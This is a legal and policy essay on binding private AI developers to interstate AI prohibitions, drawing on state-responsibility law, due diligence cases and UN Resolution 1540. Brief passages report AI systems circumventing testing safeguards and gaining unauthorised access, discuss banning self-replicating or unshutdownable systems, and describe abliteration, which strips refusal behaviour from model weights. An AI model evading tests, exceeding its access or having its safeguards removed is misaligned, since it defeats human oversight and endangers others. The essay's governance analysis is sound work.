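# Binding Private AI Developers to Prohibitions Agreed Between States

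## Who an interstate prohibition binds, and who builds AI

A treaty is an agreement between states and, as a rule, binds only those that join it. This caused little trouble for much of arms control, because the United States and the Soviet Union owned the missiles they agreed to limit. But private companies train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. Some companies publish their models for anyone to download, and people all over the world alter the copies.

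Suppose governments agree on a red line, meaning a prohibition between states that rules out some AI use, capability or behaviour altogether. For example, they agree that no AI system may copy itself onto new computers without a human's permission. A company then builds a system that does this, or a student produces one by altering a downloaded model. Neither the company nor the student signed the agreement. Whether any state has broken it depends on rules about state responsibility that are much older than AI. Whether anyone can stop or punish the company is a separate question that depends almost entirely on national law.

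### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

The best-known campaign for such prohibitions is the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025), an open letter. Two non-profit organisations, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, manage the letter, which they launched on 22 September 2025, around the 80th session of the UN General Assembly. According to *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, more than 200 prominent people and 50 organisations signed at the launch. More than 300 people and 90 organisations have now signed. They include OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and the Chinese developer Z.ai, and a red line would have to reach both companies.

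The signatories urge governments to agree on red lines, with "robust enforcement mechanisms", by the end of 2026. They do not endorse a particular list, but the organisers offer examples. Some concern uses, such as handing nuclear launch authority to an AI system or using AI for mass surveillance. Others concern behaviours, and would bar anyone from developing a system that can replicate itself without explicit human authorisation, or one that people cannot immediately shut down after losing control of it.

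A ban on a use binds whoever operates the system, while a ban on a behaviour binds the developer, even before anyone has used the system. The essay on the OECD's site would require developers to show in advance that their systems will not behave in prohibited ways, much as a nuclear operator must show a very low probability of failure before starting a plant. The essay concedes that developers of today's large language models probably cannot show this. The scheme also assumes that a regulator can find the developer beforehand, which is a safe assumption for only some developers.

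In early December 2026, with less than four weeks to the deadline, no such agreement exists. The organisers had described two more modest outcomes for the end of the year: a General Assembly resolution inviting negotiations, or a joint ministerial statement launching talks on a binding treaty. The main declarations of the autumn do neither. In September the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, called for international red lines before the Human Rights Council (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*). Two weeks later leaders and ministers of 20 countries, with the president of the European Commission, issued *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published by the President of Finland's office. They asked companies for mandatory testing before deployment and asked UN members to "explore creating an international institution", but they listed no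 prohibitions. Neither the United States nor China had signed when the text came out (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*).

On 9 November, nine governments and nine companies signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published by the Government of the Netherlands. It contains commitments on evaluation, incident reporting and accountability, but again no list of forbidden systems. On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged states to develop a multilateral framework for AI risk within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). That deadline falls in late 2027, and the framework need not contain any red lines. The next day, Guterres told the Security Council that accountability must also reach the companies that build AI systems, according to Xinhua's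 *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

The hard part is applying a prohibition agreed between states to private developers. The organisers of the *Global Call* expect three layers of enforcement: a treaty to harmonise the rules, national governments to turn the treaty into domestic law, and an international technical body, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, to verify compliance. National governments would handle licences, compulsory audits and penalties, so the treaty would apply to a company almost entirely through its own government's laws.

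### Four kinds of developer

"AI developer" covers people and firms over whom a government has very different amounts of power.

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, are companies that train the most capable AI models, though each law sets its own threshold for who counts. There are few of them, they are well known, and they depend on large data centres, salaried staff and paying customers. A government that wants to inspect or fine one can easily find it.

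A publisher of open weights releases a model's trained parameters so that anyone can download, run and modify the model, as Mistral AI and Z.ai have done. The publisher may be as large and visible as any frontier developer, and may well be one. But a government can intervene in the ordinary way only before publication, because afterwards copies sit on private machines in many countries and neither the publisher nor the government can recall them.

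A small group, such as a start-up, a university team or a criminal gang, can also build AI without owning a data centre. It pays a cloud provider for access to chips, possibly in another country, and with enough of them it can train its own model or substantially retrain a published one. The group may be hard to spot, but the provider has a building, a power supply and customer records.

The hardest case is the individual who modifies a downloaded model at home. One common modification is abliteration, which finds the internal pattern that produces refusals and removes it from the weights, so the model complies with requests it used to refuse. The companies that signed the Paris Declaration acknowledged the risk from abliteration and said they wanted to address it while preserving the benefits of open-weight development. They also committed to mechanisms for shutting down model operations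 "within their control", which excludes copies on other people's computers.

Several of these actors can work on the same model in turn. A company in one country publishes it, a group in a second country retrains it on servers in a third, and someone in a fourth removes the remaining safeguards and causes damage in a fifth. Anyone proposing a theory of state responsibility for AI has to explain which of these countries' governments did something wrong, and what it was.

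### When private conduct counts as the state's

A state commits a wrongful act under international law if conduct that counts as its own breaches one of its international obligations. The rules of attribution determine whose conduct counts as the state's. The United Nations' *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001) is the standard statement of these rules. It is a set of articles adopted by the International Law Commission, the UN's expert body for codifying international law. The articles are not a treaty, but lawyers regard nearly all of them as customary law, which binds states without a signature.

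By default, international law does not attribute the conduct of residents, nationals or locally incorporated companies to the state. This is partly to limit states' liability to what they do as organisations and partly to respect the autonomy of people who act on their own account. So when a company registered in Delaware trains a model, its conduct is not attributed to the United States, however dangerous the model is. Four of the articles set out the main exceptions.

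- Article 4 covers organs of the state: ministries, armies, courts, legislatures, and also provinces and cities. If a defence ministry's own laboratory trains the forbidden self-copying system, the state has done it. Under Article 7 this holds even if the laboratory's staff disobeyed instructions, provided they were acting in their official capacity.
- Article 5 covers bodies that are not organs but that national law empowers to exercise governmental authority, while they are using that authority. A private firm with legal powers to run border checks would qualify for its border work. Training a commercial chatbot would not.
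- Article 8 covers people who in fact act on a state's instructions, or under its direction or control.
- Article 11 covers conduct that a state acknowledges and adopts as its own afterwards. When militants seized the US embassy in Tehran in 1979, they were at first acting for themselves. The International Court of Justice (ICJ) found in 1980 that the occupation became Iran's own act once Iran's leaders had endorsed it and decided to prolong it. A government that took over a company's forbidden system and kept it running would be in a similar position. Praising the company would not be enough.

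Most of the argument has been over "control" in Article 8. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the ICJ held the United States responsible for financing, training and equipping the contras, a rebel force. It refused to treat the contras' abuses in general as American acts, because heavy subsidies and even general control over a dependent force did not show that the United States had directed the abuses. Nicaragua would have had to prove that the United States had "effective control" of the particular operations in which the abuses happened.

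The International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia preferred a looser test in its *Tadić* appeal judgment of 1999. It held that "overall control" of an organised armed group was sufficient, meaning that the state helped plan and supervise the group's military operations as well as paying for them. The ICJ returned to the point in the *Bosnian Genocide* case (2007), which concerned the killing of more than 7,000 men and boys at Srebrenica. It found that the Bosnian Serb forces were not so completely dependent on Serbia that they amounted to a Serbian state organ, and that Serbia did not have effective control of the operation, although it had financed the Bosnian Serb army and paid some of its officers. The court also rejected overall control as a test of state responsibility, reasoning that it stretched the link between a state's conduct and its responsibility almost to breaking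 point.

Under the test applied to the contras, a government can subsidise an AI company's electricity, buy its products and hold shares in it without a forbidden training run becoming the government's act. Even full state ownership is not enough by itself, since international law generally treats a company as separate from its owner. In one case, a state-owned oil company's seizure of property did not count as the state's act because nobody proved that the state had used its ownership to direct the seizure. The training run would count as the government's act if the government ordered the company to carry it out or directed the run itself.

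Attribution therefore covers government laboratories and contractors acting on government instructions, but it does not cover the ordinary business of any of the four kinds of private developer. States can agree to a stricter rule by treaty, as they have for activities in outer space, but without such a treaty the general law applies.

### Due diligence

A state can be at fault for failing to act against private conduct even when that conduct is not attributed to it, because the wrongful act is the state's own inaction. In the Tehran case, the militants' acts on the first day were not Iran's, but Iran was already in breach because it had done nothing to protect the embassy. The duty to take reasonable steps against harm by private actors within a state's jurisdiction is called due diligence.

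The modern case law begins with *Corfu Channel* (1949). Two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters in 1946, and more than forty sailors died. Britain could not prove who had laid the mines, but the ICJ held Albania responsible because it must have known about the minefield and had given no warning. The Court said that every state has a duty not to allow its territory "knowingly" to be used against the rights of other states. Albania's responsibility therefore depended on its knowledge. Control of territory did not by itself prove that Albania knew, but the Court allowed Britain to rely on inference from circumstances because a foreign victim can rarely collect evidence inside another state.

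*Pulp Mills* (2010) brought the duty closer to industrial regulation. Argentina sued Uruguay over pulp mills that foreign companies planned on the river between the two countries. One of the mills went into operation. The ICJ explained that due diligence requires a state to adopt suitable rules, enforce them vigilantly, and monitor operators, including private ones. Uruguay had broken its procedural duty to inform the joint river commission before authorising the mills. But Argentina failed to prove that Uruguay had been careless about pollution, and substantive carelessness is difficult for an outsider to show.

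In the *Bosnian Genocide* judgment, the Court refused to attribute the killings to Serbia but found that Serbia had breached its separate duty to prevent genocide. That duty depends heavily on a state's influence over the perpetrators, and Serbia had more influence over the Bosnian Serb leadership than anyone else but did not use it. The Court awarded Bosnia no compensation for this failure because it could not conclude that the genocide would have been averted if Serbia had tried. A state that sues another for failing to restrain an AI developer could likewise prove the breach but receive no compensation, if it cannot show that intervention would have prevented the harm.

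The ICJ's latest major statement is its advisory opinion on climate change of 23 July 2025. The opinion was unanimous, only the fifth such in nearly 80 years according to ASIL, the American Society of International Law. The judges confirmed a customary duty to prevent significant harm across borders, which states owe to the international community as a whole, as the law firm Gilbert + Tobin's *A landmark climate verdict* explained. They also dealt directly with private emitters. A state can be responsible for failing to take the regulatory measures needed to limit emissions by companies under its jurisdiction, even though the emissions themselves are not the state's. Replace "emissions" with "training runs" and one has most of the legal argument for holding governments answerable for AI companies. (Advisory opinions do not bind states, and the science of emissions is a good deal more settled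 than the science of AI risk.)

### Conduct and result

Due diligence is an obligation of conduct, which a state meets by making a proper effort, even if the harm occurs. An obligation of result requires a state to bring about a stated outcome, and the state breaches it if that outcome does not occur.

Suppose a government enforces the rule against self-copying AI by licensing large developers, requiring cloud providers to check their customers and investigating tips promptly. An unknown individual then modifies a downloaded model at home, and it begins copying itself across the internet. The government has complied if the treaty requires each party to take all reasonable measures to prevent such systems, but not if a party is in breach whenever such a system starts on its territory.

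A strict duty of result gives governments the stronger incentive and avoids disputes over what was reasonable. But no government can guarantee that individuals at home will comply, at least without surveillance that many would find worse than the breach, and states tend not to sign agreements they know they will violate. A duty of result is much more plausible for the handful of frontier developers.

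A treaty can also combine obligations of result and conduct. In its climate opinion, the ICJ treated preparing and communicating a national climate plan under the Paris Agreement as an obligation of result, and pursuing measures to achieve the plan as one of conduct. An AI treaty could similarly require each party to have a criminal prohibition and a working regulator by a fixed date, with no excuses for missing it, and then to enforce the prohibition with due diligence.

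### Whether due diligence already covers AI developers

Some lawyers and policy researchers think states already owe such a duty, in which case part of a red-lines treaty would merely spell out existing law. Just Security's *Governing AI Agents Globally*, by staff of the non-profit Partnership on AI, says that international law "arguably" imposes a duty of care on states that allow AI agents (systems that act with little human supervision) to be developed in their territory. On this view, the duty covers harm to other states and to people and companies abroad, whether from malfunction or misuse.

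The same paper raises two of the doubts. An AI agent's actions are not in themselves the conduct of any state, and states are generally responsible only for harm they could have foreseen, whereas an agent may do something nobody predicted. The first doubt does not seem decisive, because the duty of due diligence applies to conduct that is not attributable to a state. Foreseeability is the more serious objection, but events have weakened it. The leaders who signed the September 2026 call wrote that capable AI systems had recently circumvented testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real-world systems. Their governments will find it hard to argue that later incidents of the same kind were unforeseeable.

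Governments disagree about whether due diligence is a binding obligation at all in cyberspace. The Netherlands argued in 2019 that it is. Israel in 2020 and Britain in 2021 were unconvinced, because states had described the corresponding UN norm as voluntary. Britain also saw too little state practice to establish a specific customary rule. A government that doubts the obligation covers malicious code could also doubt that it covers model weights.

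The general duty of due diligence probably covers AI developers, since nothing in *Corfu Channel* or *Pulp Mills* depends on the technology involved. But it does not settle which capabilities are intolerable, how much testing is enough, or whether letting a company publish its model weights is careless. A red line would supply that standard. The duty also varies with a state's means and knowledge, so a country with no AI expertise owes less than one that hosts a frontier developer.

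### From treaty to national law

An agreement between states on that standard does not by itself bind the company. International law imposes duties directly on individuals for a few crimes such as genocide, but companies mostly face voluntary guidance, in particular the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, as Just Security noted. To bind a firm, a state needs national implementation, meaning a statute that forbids the conduct, an agency that looks for violations, and a penalty. In Britain and other countries that keep treaties separate from domestic law, a treaty changes nobody's legal duties until the legislature acts. In countries where treaties enter domestic law automatically, prosecutors usually still need a statute that defines the offence and sets the punishment.

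If the legislature never acts, the treaty still binds the state. In the *Wimbledon* case of 1923, Germany cited its own neutrality orders to defend its refusal to let a ship through the Kiel Canal. The Permanent Court of International Justice, the ICJ's predecessor, held that national orders could not prevail over the Treaty of Versailles. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties now contains the same rule. A federal state cannot avoid responsibility for what its provinces do either, because Article 4 of the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility treats their organs as organs of the state. These rules do not bind the company, which can lawfully keep doing what its government has promised other governments to prevent.

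A statute also needs a ground of jurisdiction, and the two least controversial are territory and nationality. A state may regulate conduct on its soil, including acts that only begin or end there, and its own nationals wherever they are. A company's nationality normally follows its place of incorporation and registered office, which the ICJ treated as the traditional rule in *Barcelona Traction* (1970). A foreign subsidiary is therefore usually a foreign company, even if its parent makes every decision. Some states also regulate foreign conduct because of its effects at home, but other states often object.

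A state may also have the power to make a rule but not to enforce it abroad. In the *Lotus* case (1927), the Permanent Court of International Justice let Turkey prosecute a French officer over a collision on the high seas, but it stressed that no state may exercise its power on another state's territory without permission. A government can outlaw what its citizen does on servers abroad, but it needs the other government's help to seize them.

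| Developer | Hold through territory | Hold through nationality | What escapes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Frontier developer | Offices, data centres, sales | Place of incorporation | A company that relocates to a state outside the treaty |
| Publisher of open weights | Staff, hosting servers | Place of incorporation | Copies already abroad |
| Small group renting computing power | The provider's data centre, the members' location | Members' citizenship | A group and provider that both sit in non-party states |
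| Individual modifying a model | Home and equipment | Citizenship | Anyone the authorities never notice |

The organisers of the *Global Call* say a treaty is needed because, without common rules, companies could evade a strict state by moving to a lax one. A treaty prevents this only among the states that join it and pass the necessary laws. In 2004 the Security Council tried to prevent such evasion everywhere for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons through Resolution 1540, which ordered every state to adopt laws against private actors.

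## Resolution 1540: a duty on every state to police private actors

The Security Council had a recent example of such evasion. Abdul Qadeer Khan ran the laboratory that enriched uranium for Pakistan's atomic bomb, and by the 1990s he was also selling enrichment technology to Libya, Iran and North Korea. He sold gas centrifuges, which enrich uranium by spinning it at high speed as a gas, and the designs for building them. Many of the people who made, brokered and shipped the goods were private businessmen working in countries where much of what they did was legal.

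### A centrifuge factory in Malaysia

The best-documented branch of the business used a factory outside Kuala Lumpur. Malaysia's Inspector General of Police (2004) published a detailed account in February 2004, three months after American and British intelligence officers asked for help. B. S. A. Tahir, a Sri Lankan businessman based in Dubai and an associate of Khan's, had ordered metal parts worth about 13 million ringgit (some $3.4 million) from Scomi Precision Engineering (SCOPE). The firm had about 30 permanent staff and made parts for cars and the oil industry. Tahir sent in a consultant, Urs Tinner, to choose and install the machines. According to the police, the staff believed the parts were for oil and gas. Tinner took back each drawing once the workers had finished the component, saying he was protecting trade secrets.

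SCOPE bought 300 tonnes of aluminium from the Singapore subsidiary of a German company. The metal was not a controlled item, so the purchase raised no suspicion. The factory turned it into 14 types of component and shipped them to Dubai in four batches between December 2002 and August 2003. *NONPROLIFERATION*, a Council on Foreign Relations briefing on the network, says a trading company in Dubai loaded the shipments onto a German ship bound for Libya via Italy. On 4 October 2003 officials searched the ship, the BBC China, in the port of Taranto and confiscated five containers.

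The police concluded that SCOPE had broken no law. Malaysia belonged to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), but the police read the treaty as controlling materials such as uranium and plutonium, not centrifuge parts. Malaysia's Atomic Energy Licensing Act did not cover such parts either. Malaysian nuclear experts who looked at photographs of the seized goods could not say with confidence what they were for, because similar parts are used in ordinary industrial machinery.

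Malaysiakini's *Najib hopes report will end claims of Malaysian nuclear tie* reported that the company belonged to the prime minister's son, so this finding needs some caution. The police also read the NPT generously. Blackford (2005), in *Multilateral Nuclear Export Controls After the A.Q. Khan Network*, points out that the treaty does restrict exports of equipment "especially designed or prepared" for making nuclear material. But it does not specify which equipment that is. Groups of supplier countries had drawn up lists, but Malaysia did not belong to those groups. So Malaysian law did have a gap, regardless of who owned the factory. Malaysia detained Tahir later in 2004 under an internal security law that allowed detention without trial, and released him in 2008.

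### The vote of 28 April 2004

The plan for a resolution slightly predated the scandal. In September 2003, before the search at Taranto, President George W. Bush announced that the United States would ask the Council to make states criminalise private trade in weapons of mass destruction. *UN Security Council Resolution 1540*, by the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will, gives this history. The United States circulated a draft to the other four permanent members (Russia, China, France and Britain) in December, and the five argued over it for months before the ten elected members saw it. Meanwhile, Khan confessed on Pakistani television in February 2004. President Pervez Musharraf pardoned him in return for his cooperation, according to NTI's *aq khan revelations*, and kept him under house arrest.

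On 22 April the Council held an open debate in which more than a third of the UN's members spoke. Six days later all fifteen Council members voted for the resolution.

The Council acted under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which gives it powers to deal with threats to international peace. Every UN member has agreed in the Charter to carry out the Council's decisions, so Resolution 1540 bound them all without signature or ratification. Other tools had left gaps. The Stimson Center's *The Implementation of UN Security Council Resolution 1540* describes the weapons treaties of the time as a patchwork with different memberships. The Proliferation Security Initiative, an American-led arrangement for intercepting suspect cargoes, was voluntary and open only to invited states.

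The one clear precedent was Resolution 1373, which the Council passed 17 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. It ordered every state to criminalise the financing of terrorism.

### What the text requires

A footnote defines a non-state actor as an "individual or entity, not acting under the lawful authority of any State" in an activity that the resolution covers. This includes companies, universities, smugglers and hobbyists as well as terrorists. It also includes a government scientist who sells secrets without permission, as Pakistan said Khan had done. It excludes a defence contractor that builds missiles for its own government under a lawful contract.

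The main duties are in the first three paragraphs of the text, which the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) reprints.

Paragraph 1 bars states from giving "any form of support" to non-state actors that try to develop, acquire, move or use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or the means of delivering them. If a ministry helps such a group, the state is in breach because of what the ministry did, even if the ministry did not control the group.

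Paragraph 2 requires every state to "adopt and enforce appropriate effective laws" that prohibit non-state actors from making, acquiring, possessing, developing, transporting, transferring or using these weapons. The laws must also cover attempts, accomplices, assistance and financing. Paragraph 2 does not explicitly require the prohibition to be criminal, although a fine would hardly be an effective response to someone building a nerve-gas device.

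Paragraph 3 deals with what people need in order to make the weapons. The resolution calls these "related materials", and its definition includes equipment and technology as well as substances. States must have four kinds of control:

- accounting for sensitive items, so that somebody notices if they go missing;
- physical protection, such as guards and locks;
- border controls and policing against smuggling and illicit brokering;
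- export controls, meaning rules on what may leave the country and for whom, with civil or criminal penalties.

The export rules must also cover goods that pass through a country or are re-exported, and the finance and transport behind a sale. With such rules in force, the authorities in Dubai would at least have had a legal reason to look at Tahir's containers. They might still have missed the parts if nobody had listed them, because "related materials" are only those items that appear in treaties, supplier arrangements or national control lists. The resolution is weak on this point, since paragraph 6 only calls on states to draw up national lists "when necessary".

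States must comply where a Security Council resolution says the Council "decides", as in paragraphs 1 to 3, but "calls upon" is generally a request. Paragraph 8, which covers the private sector, calls upon states to find ways to "work with and inform industry and the public" about their obligations under the new laws. Some states have taken this seriously. Germany has hosted an annual conference for industry since 2011, which grew into a series of regional meetings, and in 2023 it began similar work with universities. In March 2026 the logistics company DHL explained to the UN's experts on the resolution how it screens shipments, customers and vendors against sanctions lists, according to *1540er Issue #4* (2026), a newsletter from the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA). Because a firm like DHL handles goods for thousands of exporters, its checks can catch customers that inspectors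 will never visit.

Paragraph 5 provides that the resolution does not alter rights and duties under the NPT or the chemical and biological weapons conventions. The five permanent members, which the NPT recognises as nuclear-weapon states, therefore gave up none of their own weapons by voting for it.

### What "appropriate effective" leaves open

The resolution repeatedly uses the phrase "appropriate effective", which the Council did not define. Some vagueness was reasonable, because a uniform code would have been too weak for some states or too burdensome for others. A country with reactors and a chemical industry needs inspectors, licensing officers and guarded stores, while a small island state may need little more than a statute and a competent customs service.

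But the vagueness also makes it hard to say when a state is in breach. The duty to adopt a law is an obligation of result, so a state with no prohibition has clearly failed to meet it. The duty to enforce the law looks more like an obligation of conduct, and the resolution sets no minimum sentence, number of inspectors or test of whether controls work. It also sets no date by which the laws must exist. Its only deadline was six months for a first report, in which a state could describe steps it merely intended to take.

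Other bodies have partly filled the gap. The Stimson Center notes that many people have questioned the two adjectives because countries differ over what is appropriate, but that model laws and examples of good practice have led to a more common understanding. In 2011 the Council asked the committee that oversees the resolution to consider producing a technical reference guide, but the committee did not approve its first one until 2025, 21 years after the resolution. The guide is voluntary and covers only export controls.

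### The Committee, the matrix and the experts

That oversight body, the 1540 Committee, consists of the Council's fifteen current members. The Council created it for two years and has renewed it repeatedly, most recently in Resolution 2663 of November 2022, which extended its mandate to November 2032.

The Committee's main source of information is the national report, in which a government describes its own laws and controls. A group of experts assists the Committee and enters these measures in a matrix, a standard table for each state. The rows follow the duties in the resolution, and the columns separate nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. For example, the experts look for a law that prohibits a private person from possessing a biological weapon, and separately for a penalty. Blanks suggest where a state may need help. The Committee does not treat the matrix as a measure of compliance,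 and it publishes no ranking.

A state can ask for help, and the Committee tries to match the request with a donor. According to the 1540 Committee's *Briefing to the Security Council by the Chair* (2025), 46 states and 20 organisations have offered assistance, but only five new requests arrived in 2025. States may also write a voluntary action plan, and 39 have done so. Peer review, in which other states assess a country's performance, happens only at that country's request. Belarus, Kyrgyzstan and Tajikistan reviewed one another in 2017.

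The Stimson Center reports that the experts have no agreed mandate to approach a government unprompted and may not directly suggest how a particular state could best carry out the resolution. They also have no system for ranking risks, so each state sets its priorities based on what it already cares about and where it can easily find help.

The resolution provides no sanctions or other enforcement mechanism against a state with weak laws, whereas under the money-laundering regime such a state can face serious consequences. The Council reserved the right to "take further decisions" and could in principle impose sanctions under Chapter VII. But it would have to vote for them case by case, and any permanent member could veto them to protect itself or an ally.

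### The record after 22 years

The 1540 Committee finished its last comprehensive review in 2022, according to its chair's briefing to the Security Council. In November 2025 the chair said that the review had found significant progress, but that full implementation "remains a long-term task". In March 2026, several Council members were still pointing to uneven capacities and limited access to technical help, particularly in developing countries, according to UNODA.

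Capacity matters because some of the duties are much more expensive to carry out than others. A legislature can prohibit private nuclear weapons quickly, often by copying a model law, and with little domestic opposition. Controls on borders and materials need trained officials, laboratories, databases and annual funding, and they hinder legitimate business. The same would probably be true of an AI red line. A state could easily ban self-copying AI systems by statute, but to find out what is running in a data centre, it would need staff who could earn far more at the company they inspect.

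The national reports and the matrix record the laws and measures a state has on paper, but not whether it enforces them. A state may have an excellent export statute but nobody at the port who can recognise a centrifuge part. According to UNODA, officials from Japan, the Philippines and elsewhere made the same point at a forum in Manila in March 2026, saying that licensing procedures and control lists are no longer enough to measure success and that practice matters equally.

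The Khan network is evidence for this. It bought goods from companies in at least seven established supplier countries, including Germany, Switzerland, Japan and Britain, according to an Agence France-Presse report on a 2007 study by the International Institute for Strategic Studies, a London think tank. The Malaysian police complained, with some justice, that most of the people involved came from European countries that already had the rules Malaysia lacked. According to a review in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, the institute concluded that the network profited most from weak export controls and from the fatalism of Western suppliers, many of whom reasoned that if they refused an order, somebody else would fill it.

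Better laws would have removed only one of the traders' reasons for choosing Malaysia. *Exploring the use of 'third countries' in proliferation networks* (Salisbury, 2018) compares Khan's Malaysian operation with Iranian and North Korean procurement through the same country, and argues that personal connections and a country's level of development often matter as much as lax regulation. Tahir had married a Malaysian and held permanent residency there, and the country had workshops that could machine aluminium precisely.

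Controls still achieved something. Blackford notes that established suppliers had not exported a complete enrichment or reprocessing plant since the 1970s, and that Iran and Libya might never have needed Khan if they could have bought the equipment openly. On this view, controls had pushed the trade into a slower and riskier channel, and the failures were mostly among new suppliers and careless enforcers. But this success depended on the item being difficult to make. A centrifuge programme needs thousands of precise parts, and each shipment is another chance for someone to notice, whereas an AI model can be copied in a single download.

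It is harder to say how much of the later progress is due to Resolution 1540. By 2007 South Korea, South Africa and Singapore had all introduced export controls, according to Agence France-Presse, while Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates still lacked laws on nuclear-related trade. The Emirates passed one later that year. Malaysia did so in 2010, six years after the Council's order and the publicity about the factory near Kuala Lumpur. The resolution meant that these governments could no longer claim that no rule applied to them, but it evidently did not make them act quickly. The scandal and American pressure would have pushed them towards legislation in any case.

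A national statute hardly matters in some places. Islamic State made sulphur mustard, a blister agent, and used it in Syria in 2015, on territory where no government could enforce its laws.

### The position in 2026

Of the UN's 193 members, 185 have submitted at least one report, but many reports are old. Liberia, for example, last reported in 2013. States have also named 157 national points of contact, the officials who are supposed to answer the Committee's questions. The Stimson Center surveyed 105 such officials in 2020, and many of the 34 who replied found reporting difficult and were unclear about their role. Six of the eleven members of ASEAN, the Southeast Asian regional association, have an export control law.

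The 1540 Committee's work has meanwhile stalled repeatedly. In March 2026 only six of the nine seats on its group of experts were filled, and the Committee had no chair because Council members were still arguing over who would chair which committee, according to Security Council Report's *Non-Proliferation* (2026), a briefing by an independent organisation that follows the Council. The United States, which held the Council's rotating presidency that month, therefore had to present the annual update. In 2025 the Committee had failed to agree on any of six drafts of its yearly work programme, and speakers at a Council meeting called for an end to the "political deadlock", according to the United Nations' *9973rd Meeting (AM)*. The Committee accepted the first draft of the 2026 programme, partly because the British drafters had deliberately left out anything likely to cause a dispute.

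Most of the dispute is about the experts. They need the Committee's approval for their proposals, and a single objection can block one. The United States wants looser oversight of the experts, while Russia wants them under strict direction and opposes what it regards as attempts to expand their mandate. At the UN Security Council's *8977th meeting* (2022), Russia argued that the Committee should not become an "invigilator, controller or judge" or interfere in states' internal affairs. The dispute keeps experts away from meetings where they could be useful. In *Resolution 1540 remains as important to international security today*, a statement to the Council in March 2026, the British diplomat Jennifer MacNaughtan complained that "unwarranted objections" had kept them from regional and thematic events.

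Russia's position may be self-interested, but it has some merit. Governments report candidly about their weaknesses partly because nobody will punish them for it, and they might report less honestly to a Committee that judged them. But because the Committee does not judge them, after 22 years no international body can say authoritatively which states enforce their laws.

The next chance to change this is the comprehensive review that Resolution 2663 requires by December 2027 (United Nations, *9204th Meeting (AM)*, 2022). The experts began updating the matrices for the review this year. Giving them new powers would require agreement among the same states, which cannot currently agree about attendance at seminars.

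### Was the Council legislating for the world?

The most serious legal objection to Resolution 1540 is that the fifteen governments on the Security Council told all the others what laws to pass, without setting a time limit or pointing to a particular crisis or country. States normally consent to such obligations by joining a treaty.

India, which was not on the Council in 2004, objected to the Council's tendency "to assume new and wider powers of legislation on behalf of the international community". Since the Council would both define the rules and monitor them, India asked, "who will monitor the monitors?" It also said it would not accept external standards on matters within its parliament's jurisdiction. Pakistan, then an elected member, voted for the text but argued that a body in which five nuclear powers hold vetoes was a poor choice to oversee non-proliferation. Indonesia was still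 voicing unease in 2007 about the Council's legislative role, Reaching Critical Will reported, and Cuba worried that deliberately ambiguous provisions could serve as cover for actions that breached the Charter. Much of this reflected an older grievance, voiced by South Africa, Iran and others, that the nuclear powers were tightening controls on everyone else while neglecting their own duty to disarm.

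Legal scholars disagreed about whether the Charter allows the Council to legislate. Chapter VII lets the Council act once it has found a threat to the peace. Björn Elberling argued in 2005 that this is a power to deal with concrete situations, much as police deal with incidents, and that it does not extend to general rules of indefinite duration. Stefan Talmon, also in 2005, thought that the Council may legislate if the rule addresses a threat to the peace and is necessary and proportionate. The main question is whether a threat can be a type of conduct, such as private trafficking in nuclear parts anywhere in the world, or must be something that particular people are doing in a particular place.

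The Charter's wording supports Talmon's view. It does not confine "threat to the peace" to single events, and its list of non-military measures is open-ended. There was also a practical argument for using a resolution, since a new treaty would have taken years and the countries most useful to smugglers could have stayed out. The sponsors also made concessions. The resolution lets states follow "their national procedures", protects existing treaty rights and refers to cooperation through international organisations, which the Stimson Center says was a response to the criticism.

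Later practice has largely settled the legal question for this resolution, since states have not treated it as void. Nearly every state has reported under it. India passed a law on weapons of mass destruction in 2005, and in February 2026 it trained customs and export officials from nine Asian and African countries to implement the resolution. But India never withdrew its argument, and a government can comply with a rule while disliking how it was made.

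The question of legitimacy is less settled, and a similar resolution on AI would be more open to challenge. In 2004 practically every government already agreed that private groups should not have nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. The Council imposed a method of enforcing a prohibition that most states had accepted by treaty, and it did not need to define the three kinds of weapon. No treaty prohibits any AI capability or behaviour in that way, so the Council would have to create both the prohibition and the method of enforcing it.

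### Would the permanent members do the same for AI?

A company could not escape a Security Council resolution by moving to a state that had declined to join, as it could with a treaty on AI red lines. But the resolution would need nine votes and no veto, and the United States and China, which host most of the leading developers, could each veto it.

Resolution 1540 required little of the Security Council's five permanent members when it was adopted in 2004. None of them wanted private groups to have nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, their own arsenals were untouched, and the new work fell mainly on countries like Malaysia. An AI resolution that covered frontier developers would instead mainly target companies in the permanent members' own countries, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Z.ai, which their governments regard as national assets. The US and Chinese governments would each want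 to know whether the other was really enforcing the rule, but the procedures of Resolution 1540 would show them only that both countries had passed a law.

The definition of a non-state actor would also cause trouble, because it excludes anyone acting under a state's lawful authority. If the Council copied it, a developer training a model under a defence contract might fall outside the prohibition, and a government could try to exempt a favoured company by authorising its work. The loophole matters less for nerve gas, because other treaties prohibit states from having nerve gas too.

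Relations on the Council are also poor. In March 2026 China and Russia voted against holding a meeting on non-proliferation that the United States had scheduled, but it went ahead with 11 votes in favour, according to Security Council Report's *April 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026). Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026) reported that in September the Council prepared its first statement on terrorism in five years, after talks that were reportedly tense, partly because of language on new technology. Such statements do not legally oblige states to pass national laws.

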